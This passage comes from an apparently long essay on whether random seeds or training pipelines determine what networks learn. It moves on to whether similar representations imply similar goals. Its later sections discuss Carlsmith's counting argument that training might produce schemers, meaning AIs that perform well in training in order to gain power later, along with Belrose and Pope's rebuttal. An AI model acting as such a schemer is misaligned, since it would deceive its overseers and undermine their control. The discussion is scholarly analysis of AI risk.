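| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 77.9–78.4% |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 79.7–83.4% |

The best ensemble paired the base model (76.5% accuracy) with ALIGN (75.5%), which had learned to match web pictures with their captions. Together they reached 83.4%, a gain of almost 7 points, while adding a reseeded copy of the base model gained less than 1. The ALIGN pair had more pictures that only one model got right. The published figures also imply that averaging got about 80% of these pictures right, compared with about 60% for the reseeded pair.

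This happens because models trained in different ways are good at different things. A version of CLIP, which also learned from captions, was better at recognising human-made objects, while the ResNet was better at nature. Features also overlapped less between networks trained in different ways. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the features of two networks and counted how many a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. It needed 2,304 for reseeded pairs, 1,392 for pairs with different architectures and 512 for pairs with different datasets.

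However, models trained on a different dataset usually had a different architecture and settings too, and often a different objective. One of the four models in the table's last row learned from ordinary labels on a larger version of ImageNet, and its score of 12.5% was no higher than those of many models that differed only in architecture. The two highest scores, 21.4% and 23.0%, came from caption-trained models that had never trained on ImageNet's labels. A smaller caption-trained model scored 16.9% after the researchers fitted a classifier to its features using those labels. The study is good evidence that some pipeline changes matter far more than the seed, but it can't show how much of the effect comes from the data alone.

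In such comparisons, it is important to match the networks' accuracy. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, trained large populations of small classifiers to read handwritten digits. Networks that differed only in their seed gave the same answer 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 67.7% for networks with varied settings. But the networks with varied settings were also less accurate, averaging 80% rather than 91%, and the standard deviation of their accuracy was 31 points rather than 1. Some of the extra disagreement therefore came from networks that had hardly learned the task.

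### Comparisons of language models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for language models, though without matching the models for accuracy. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, they estimated the divergence between models from the probabilities each model assigned to 10,000 texts.

| Models compared | Median divergence (bits per byte) |
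|---|---|
| Pythia models with different seeds | 0.12 |
| A base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 |

The order resembles that for image classifiers, but the gaps probably exaggerate the role of the pipeline. All the seed comparisons used one small model, and the researchers left out two seeds whose training had become unstable. The texts also came from the collection Pythia was trained on, which should make its predictions more alike. A large divergence isn't necessarily important, since rounding a model's weights to 8 bits to save memory produced a median divergence of 0.44, more than changing the seed did.

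Cognitive biases are closer to the behaviour that matters to users. Besides their dataset-swapping experiment, Itzhak and colleagues studied versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full. The biases again followed the pre-trained base model more than the fine-tuning data. This supports the view that earlier training stages matter more, although they studied only six such versions.

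Many repeated-run experiments sample even less than one whole pipeline, because their copies share a pre-trained model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* provides an estimate of how much this shared history reduces disagreement. The researchers trained small character-level models and let copies branch off at various points, each seeing the remaining data in a different order. The share of disagreement lost, relative to fully separate runs, was roughly

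0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies had in common. Copies that separated halfway through had lost about 63% of the disagreement. Training only a small set of added weights after a late branch, as many fine-tuning studies do, reduced it by a further factor of two to four.

Adding more sources of chance to a full run widens the sample much less. In 300-million-parameter language models, Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation in prediction error of 0.0076 when they varied only the starting weights, 0.0072 when they varied only the data order, and 0.0082 when they varied both. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between them are imprecise.

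### Variance within and between pipelines

The variance of any measured trait can be split into a part due to seeds and a part due to pipelines. Let Y be the trait of a system produced by choosing a pipeline at random and then a seed. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | pipeline)] + Var(E[Y | pipeline])

An experiment that changes only the random seed can estimate Var(Y | pipeline), the variance in the result Y among runs of the pipeline it uses, but not how much the average result, E[Y | pipeline], varies across pipelines.

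Suppose that three pipelines produce maze agents, and the trait is how often an agent chooses a gem over a line. The pipelines' averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. With the pipelines equally likely:

- variance within pipelines = 0.05² = 0.0025
- variance between pipelines = (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.06
- total variance = 0.0625

Seeds account for 0.0025/0.0625, or 4%, of the total variance. If each pipeline's results follow a bell curve, a researcher who ran only the middle pipeline would find about 95% of agents between 0.4 and 0.6. Ten thousand runs of that pipeline would give a very precise estimate of its average, 0.5, but would not reveal that other pipelines average 0.2 and 0.8.

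The 4% comes from the invented numbers, and chance can matter much more in practice. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how often small language models failed to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they attributed 49% of the variance in this rate to the pre-training data, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the post-training seed.

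Prediction error can be split in a similar way. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares the average error of several models, L̄, with the error of their combined prediction, L_ens, and the error of a perfect predictor, E:

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The difference L̄ − L_ens measures how much the copies disagree, and L_ens − E is the avoidable error that remains after combining them. If every copy gives the same false date for a battle with the same confidence, the copies do not disagree, so combining them does not reduce the error, and comparing more copies would not reveal it.

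In the model families studied, making models ten times larger reduced disagreement by about 17–37% and the remaining error by about 32–53%. Disagreement became a larger share of the total error, so comparing copies may become more informative as models grow. The size of this effect depends on E, which researchers can only estimate. The result is also about predicting text, whereas a preference, such as gems over lines, may have no correct answer to measure error against.

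### Outcomes too rare to see

Variance is a poor guide to rare outcomes, because a behaviour that appears in very few runs adds little to it. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of a pipeline's runs, the probability that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Only one of the 512 maze agents described earlier combined high skill with an unusual preference for the gem. If the true rate of such a behaviour is 1 in 512, the chance that it doesn't appear in any of 25 runs is about 95%, since (511/512)²⁵ = 0.952. That chance is 98% for the ten runs that PolyPythias provides at each model size, and still 37% for 512 runs. Reducing it to 5% would take about 1,530 runs.

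If 100 runs produce no cases of some harmful behaviour, its true rate could still be 3%. In the same formula, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.03, so at that rate 100 runs would produce no cases about one time in twenty. In general, zero cases in n runs rules out only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. One case in 512 runs also leaves the rate uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

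These limits apply only to the pipeline that produced the runs. Suppose a behaviour always appears under one pipeline in twenty and never under the others. A researcher who picks one pipeline at random and runs it 100 times has a 95% chance of missing the behaviour. Picking 100 pipelines independently and running each once would reduce that chance to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

This advantage holds however p varies between pipelines. Running one randomly chosen pipeline n times misses the behaviour with probability E[(1 − p)ⁿ], while running n separately chosen pipelines once each misses it with probability (1 − E[p])ⁿ. The second probability is never larger than the first, because the average of an nth power is at least the nth power of the average. So for a fixed number of runs, using more pipelines never lowers the chance of finding a rare behaviour.

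As in Brown and Young's maze experiment, one run per pipeline can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the pipeline. Two seeds per pipeline would be enough, since half the squared difference between the two runs is an unbiased estimate of the variance within that pipeline. Each estimate would be very rough, but the average over many pipelines would be useful.

### Searching for different solutions

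Researchers can search for a different solution instead of waiting for one to appear by chance. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) developed a method that searches for models that fit the same data but rely on different features. It trains several networks together, adding two penalties to the usual one for wrong answers.

One of these discourages the networks from relying on the same parts of the input. The input gradient ∇f(x) lists how much a network's output would change if each number in the input x changed slightly. For every pair of networks, the penalty is

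cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

which is 0 when the two gradients are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line.

In the earlier example of two features that always agree, the input gradient is the pair of weights. Two ordinary runs ended at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.75), which gives a penalty of 0.44. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the training data just as well and have a penalty of 0. A search could therefore return one model that uses only the animal's shape and another that uses only the background.

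On real pictures, networks can trivially avoid this penalty by responding to different isolated pixels. The other penalty prevents this by keeping each gradient close to the directions in which natural pictures vary. The method learns these directions from unlabelled pictures, preferably including some like those the networks will process later.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label. In each test, only one picture did, and the other three were random. The table shows the accuracy of the best of eight networks on each test, where guessing would score 50%. The results for the search reflect a final stage of training in which each network saw only the parts of the collage it relied on most.

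| Picture that indicates the label | Ordinary training | Search | Training on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | About 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | About 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | About 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

With ordinary training, all eight networks relied on the digit despite their different starting weights, because the digits were much easier to learn than the other pictures. Changing only the seed would therefore have suggested that the task has one solution, when it has at least four. Unlabelled images from both the training and test sets helped the search by showing that the four pictures could vary separately.

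The method also worked on real medical data, in which the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. When the benchmark's creators trained a full network with ten seeds, its accuracy on new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of one of these networks fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Accuracy on the test hospitals stayed at about 68.4% when they changed only the classifier's seed. When they trained 12 classifiers jointly with the extra penalties, some were more accurate than this and others less, and the best classifier in each search averaged 81.6%. The network had already learned features that worked in the new hospitals, but ordinary training of the final classifier left them unused.

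Accuracy on familiar hospitals did not show which classifiers would do well on new ones. The 81.6% figure is for the best classifier, and picking it requires labelled images from the new hospitals. Teney and colleagues found that 1% of those images, fewer than a thousand, would have been enough to rank the classifiers almost perfectly.

Searching for variety can also produce worse models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* tested a penalty that pushed the predictions of several language models apart. Disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models predicted text less well, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them. The penalty acted on the predictions themselves, even though good models ought to agree on most ordinary text. Teney and colleagues' method instead allows networks to give the same answers on familiar inputs, as long as they reach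 those answers in different ways.

A successful search shows only that a solution exists and that some procedure can find it. Training with the added penalties is a new pipeline, so any solution it reliably produces is in the reachable region by definition. But the search doesn't measure how often ordinary training would find the same solution, which for the collages seems to be almost never.

### The pipelines that developers use

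Developers tend to copy pipelines that have worked rather than choose at random from all feasible ones, so the variation across all feasible pipelines can overstate how much the systems they build will vary. In the invented example, if 90% of developers use the middle pipeline and 5% use each of the others, the variance between pipelines falls from 0.06 to 0.009, and the share due to seeds rises from 4% to 22%. If instead the three pipelines are equally common but their averages are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the share due to seeds is 60%. The split between seeds and pipelines therefore depends as much on which pipelines people use as on how training works.

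Some evidence suggests that developers build current language models in similar ways. Companies share much of their web text and many of their methods, which Spiro suggests could explain their models' similar forecasting errors. The attention comparison in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* provides more direct evidence. Agreement was 0.76 between models from different developers with different data and ways of splitting text into tokens, compared with 0.82 between reseeded Pythia models. On this measure, changing almost everything that developers vary reduced agreement only slightly more than changing the seed did.

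Kishino and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since random pairs of models diverged about 18 times as much as pairs that differed only in seed. Which words deserve attention depends mostly on the text, so competent models should largely agree on them, whereas divergence also reflects how confident each model is and what text it was trained on. Neither measure can show how much current pipelines differ in the goals they produce.

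The range of pipelines worth considering also depends on the purpose. For predicting next year's models, it makes sense to give most weight to the methods developers already use. Unusual pipelines matter too when judging whether anyone might build a system with some dangerous trait, because a single developer could build one.

Common practice can also change quickly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that earlier studies had found similar mistakes among high-accuracy image classifiers, nearly all of which had learned from labels in similar ways. Large-scale training on captions then produced CLIP and ALIGN, which were about as accurate but made different mistakes. A survey of the pipelines in common use in 2019 would have underestimated how much accurate classifiers differed two years later.

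## Whether similar representations imply similar goals

Most of the evidence for convergence concerns representations, whereas arguments about AI risk depend mainly on goals. Similar representations don't imply that the range of reachable goals is narrow. A small example shows that systems can represent the world similarly and still pursue very different goals.

### One representation, opposite choices

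Suppose two programs play chess, and both represent a move by two features of the resulting position:

φ = (material lead, king safety)

Each program multiplies a move's features φ by its own weights w, adds the results to get the score w · φ, and plays the move with the highest score. The first program plays to win and has weights (1, 2), while the second plays to lose and has weights (−1, −2).

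| Move | Representation φ | Score when playing to win | Score when playing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a rook | (5, 0) | 5 | −5 |
| Castle | (0, 1) | 2 | −2 |
| Give away a knight | (−3, 0) | −3 | 3 |

The first program takes the rook and the second gives away the knight. They rank the moves in exactly opposite orders, although their representations are identical and neighbour overlap and CKA are therefore both 1. Both measures would still be 1 if they were applied to the scores themselves. CKA compares kernels, which consist of products, and 5 × 2 equals (−5) × (−2). Neighbour overlap depends on the distances between scores, which are the same in both programs.

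A player who wants to lose needs to know who is ahead just as much as one who wants to win, so the example is less artificial than it looks. Similarly, Liu and colleagues reversed one language model's political opinions by changing the answers in its fine-tuning data. Both versions started from the same pre-trained representation, though fine-tuning may have altered it.

A shared representation limits goals because an agent can't prefer one of two outcomes that it represents identically. But this limit is weak in a large network. If a goal ranks options by a weighted sum of their features, and there are only two features, rotating the weight vector through a full circle swaps each pair of options twice, so n options can appear in at most n(n − 1) orders. For five options, that is 20 of the 120 possible orders. With n − 1 features or more, each possible order can be produced by some choice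 of weights, unless the options' representations happen to span fewer than n − 1 dimensions. A layer of 4,096 units could therefore support any ranking of 4,097 options.

A trained network may not store its goal in a separate set of weights. It probably represents the things that affect its choices in the most detail, so a difference in goals could produce some difference in representations. Nobody has shown that this difference is large enough to show up in similarity scores.

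### Possible goals and possible minds

The chess programs are a simple case of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) defined it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. The thesis allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

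One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answers that the thesis could be true even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent might be excellent at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand those facts fully.

The orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and Bostrom says it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to instil. He also expects that people can often predict an agent's aims. They might know what its designers intended and that the designers were competent, or that the agent is a copy of a human mind. They could also expect it to pursue intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, that help with nearly any final goal. The thesis could therefore be true even if only a narrow range of goals is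 reachable and representations converge completely, so Huh and colleagues' results are no evidence against it.

In 2012, Bostrom claimed that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That is less clear now, because language models learn a great deal about human values just by predicting text. However, a model can learn about values without adopting them.

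In *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis that is closer to the question of which goals training can produce. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligent agent they could build directly or indirectly. If so, training could produce a wide range of goals, provided that feasible methods can do so reliably enough. But the thesis is about what people could build if they tried, and Armstrong doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces a goal that nobody intended.

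Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds, with all human minds in one tiny dot, is also about possibility. Each additional mind in the space is another possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something, and another possible example for a claim that at least one does. Yudkowsky uses this to warn against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place, and recommends reasoning from how that particular AI works. The warning is sound, but the picture doesn't show how likely each kind of mind is. Networks trained by similar methods on human text and photographs could all lie in one small part of the space.

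### Goals built from shared concepts

Convergence could still make goals easier to specify and inspect. The best-known argument for this begins with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides into three claims: most physical systems affect distant things only through a short summary of their details, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and many kinds of learning system would arrive at roughly the same concepts.

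Wentworth illustrates the first claim with balls bouncing around in a closed box. Any small uncertainty about their positions soon grows until nobody can tell where a given ball is, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay fixed. Those three numbers are all that is useful for predicting the box's effects from far away. If x stands for the details of a system, y for something distant and s for the summary, then

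P(x, y | s) = P(x | s) · P(y | s)

In other words, once s is known, x gives no further information about y. Gears are another example. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only its angle of rotation.

The hypothesis matters for goals because people care about things like trees and other people, and rarely about the positions of particles. If a network has a concept that matches "person", designers can use it to specify what the network should do. In the chess example, designers can make a program more protective of its king by changing one weight, because king safety is already a feature. Without that feature, they would have to define king safety in terms of the positions of the pieces. Shared concepts would also help researchers inspect networks. After finding a concept in one network, they could look for it in the next and test how it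 affects that network's choices. Murphy and Brostow's rotations between language models suggest that such transfers already work to some extent.

*Convergence of abstractions* describes a more ambitious use. Researchers would train a system whose model of the world includes an accurate representation of human values, then build a simpler optimiser around it that uses that representation as its target. The page describes this as far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligence. Representing human values accurately doesn't ensure that a system will promote them, since a fraudster also needs an accurate idea of what the victim values.

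The match between concepts may also be too rough. Vision and language models mostly agree about broad categories and much less about finer distinctions. A person and a network might agree about which ordinary answers are honest but disagree about a few strange ones. An optimiser that searches millions of answers for the one the network scores as most honest could then easily pick one of the strange ones.

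Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said the tools to test it didn't yet exist. He proposed simulating a physical system in detail, calculating which summaries of it matter at a distance, and checking whether different kinds of network learn those summaries and whether people recognise them.

### Concepts from the world or from people

The models that Huh and colleagues compared learned mostly from material that people had made. People choose what to photograph, build cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, and write about what interests them. Networks trained on this material could share concepts because they all learned the same human habits.

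*Reality and Practice* (2026) develops this objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It accepts that representations are converging but points out that a kernel contains only relations between items. The endpoint Huh and colleagues derived is a statistic of which things occur together in the data, and the mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind it. The paper proposes instead, based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, that models converge on how people currently use words and pictures. That endpoint would move as people's habits changed.

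*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. Learning systems might likewise arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar environments. The convergence would be real and useful, but a change of architecture or training method could end it.

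Current language models learn from human text, so their concepts are likely to resemble human concepts, which might make it easier to specify goals for them. But this resemblance would depend on the training data. An agent that learned mainly by trial and error in simulations, on problems people had never written about, would be less likely to share human concepts. If Wentworth is right about the physical world, it should still learn many of them. Researchers could test this by training some networks on simulated physics or raw sensor readings and comparing their concepts with those of networks trained on text and photographs.

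### Counting the goals that fit

Some people make the opposite mistake. They note that many different systems would do well in training, and infer that training could produce almost anything, or that it will probably produce the most numerous kind.

The most developed argument of this type is about scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for an AI that seeks high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. The counting argument has four steps:

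1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the AI must value gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading happiness, because doing well in training would help with all of them.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
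4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step and uses an analogy to explain why. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The chance that he chose Chinese is 10/11, or 91%, if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if the two cuisines are equally likely. It is hard to say which is right without knowing Bob's tastes, and training may likewise favour one kind of AI over another. Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, which says that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this version is not especially principled.

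Step 2 also depends on scheming being worthwhile, which it may not be. A schemer behaves well in training so that its goal will survive. But if all schemers behave well whatever their goals, the reward does not keep any particular goal from changing, and further training could replace a goal of making paperclips with one of making staples. An AI that expected this would have less reason to scheme.

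Another version of the argument starts from the goal a partly trained AI already has. If training moves the AI to the nearest goal that earns full reward, and goals that lead to scheming are very common, the nearest one may well lead to scheming. Similarly, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the closest is probably Chinese. But it might not be if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood. Goals that lead to scheming may be clustered in the same way, because all of them extend beyond the period over which training rewards the AI. Early training will also have pushed the AI towards something close to what the designers reward, which favours ordinary goals.

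### Giving each solution a weight

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets even half of the other problems right. If training were equally likely to pick any of these functions, the network would almost certainly have failed on new problems, but it generalised.

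A network can also learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their weights were often close to those ordinary training finds, so ordinary training must strongly favour some solutions over others.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The trouble with this rule is that the answer depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints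 at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no answer until somebody specifies how the chord is chosen. For AI systems, the training pipeline does the choosing, so

P(kind of system) = Σ P(training finds s), summed over all solutions s of that kind

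Suppose there is one intended solution and 1,000 unintended ones. If training is 10,000 times as likely to find the intended solution as each unintended one, the intended solution has a probability of 10,000/11,000, or 91%. If it is only 100 times as likely, the probability is 100/1,100, or 9%. The number of unintended solutions is the same in both cases, so we can't determine the probability from it without also knowing how likely training is to find each solution.

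This is a decisive objection to the strict counting argument. It is less effective against the worry behind that argument, because Belrose and Pope's main evidence is that networks do well on held-out examples. A schemer would also do well on those. McCoy and colleagues' BERTs did too, however they handled sentences with swapped subjects and objects. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that performance in training predicts performance on data that look fairly different. But that link can be strong across models of very different ability and still be weak among models with nearly equal scores, as it was among D'Amour and colleagues' BERTs.

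Several comments on the essay defend a weighted count, which gives simpler goals more weight, as training seems to do. They still expect most of the weight to fall on goals that people wouldn't want. A weighted count also predicts that networks will generalise to held-out examples, so the addition example doesn't refute it, but nobody has measured the weights. Another comment points to the CoinRun agents that were trained with the coin moved in a few levels. Countless bizarre rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agents apparently did not learn them.

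Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. They think an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that a "goal" is only a human summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, it makes no sense to imagine training as selecting one of countless goals. Carlsmith agrees that goals in trained networks will probably be messy. But behaviour is uncertain in the same way, because several sets of habits can fit the training data and lead to different actions in new situations. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which habits will matter most in those situations. They still put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is hard to justify while that question is open.

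### What a million small networks can measure

For small networks, researchers have measured how training weights different solutions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for a function f and a training set S:

- P_SGD(f | S), the probability that training on S with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, ends at f
- P_B(f | S), the probability that a network with random weights computes f, given that it classifies everything in S correctly

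The second probability involves no training. It is how often the function appears among randomly drawn networks that fit the data. If the two probabilities match, training favours a function mainly because many settings of the weights compute it.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each network started from random weights and stopped training when it made no errors on the 10,000 training images. The researchers then recorded how each network labelled 100 test images and treated each distinct list of labels as a separate function. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. Almost no random network would fit all 10,000 training images, so they estimated P_B using Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks.

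More than half of the possible lists get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. The trained networks got fewer than two wrong on average. The same few tens of lists made up 90% of the probability under both measures, and for the most common lists, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Similar patterns appeared with film reviews, radar data and pictures of clothing, though the training method and settings also had smaller effects.

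These results strongly support Belrose and Pope's point that possible solutions should be weighted rather than counted equally. They also suggest that counting could still work, at least for such networks, if we count parameter settings instead of functions.

But the experiment identifies a function by its labels for 100 ordinary images, so it can't distinguish networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs. In the example of two features that always agree, it would count every successful run as the same function, even though some runs follow the first feature and others the second when the two conflict. Carlsmith notes that Mingard and colleagues' results are compatible with McCoy and colleagues' finding that copies of BERT generalise differently. If training resembles a random draw from the networks that fit the data, different seeds can produce networks that behave differently on other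 inputs.

It is also uncertain how far the match extends beyond small classifiers. A reinforcement-learning agent's early choices affect the data it later learns from, so the order of events may matter more than it does for a classifier trained on a fixed set of images. Carlsmith suspects that the path training takes affects the result, and regards Mingard and colleagues' findings as only weak evidence against this.

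Measuring the weights for goals would require training many agents and grouping them by what they do in situations where the goals conflict. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes come close to this on a very small scale, because the choice between a line and a gem separated agents that had all learned to reach the yellow line. For a large language model, each draw would require a full training run. Researchers would also need to know in advance which situations separate the goals they are worried about.
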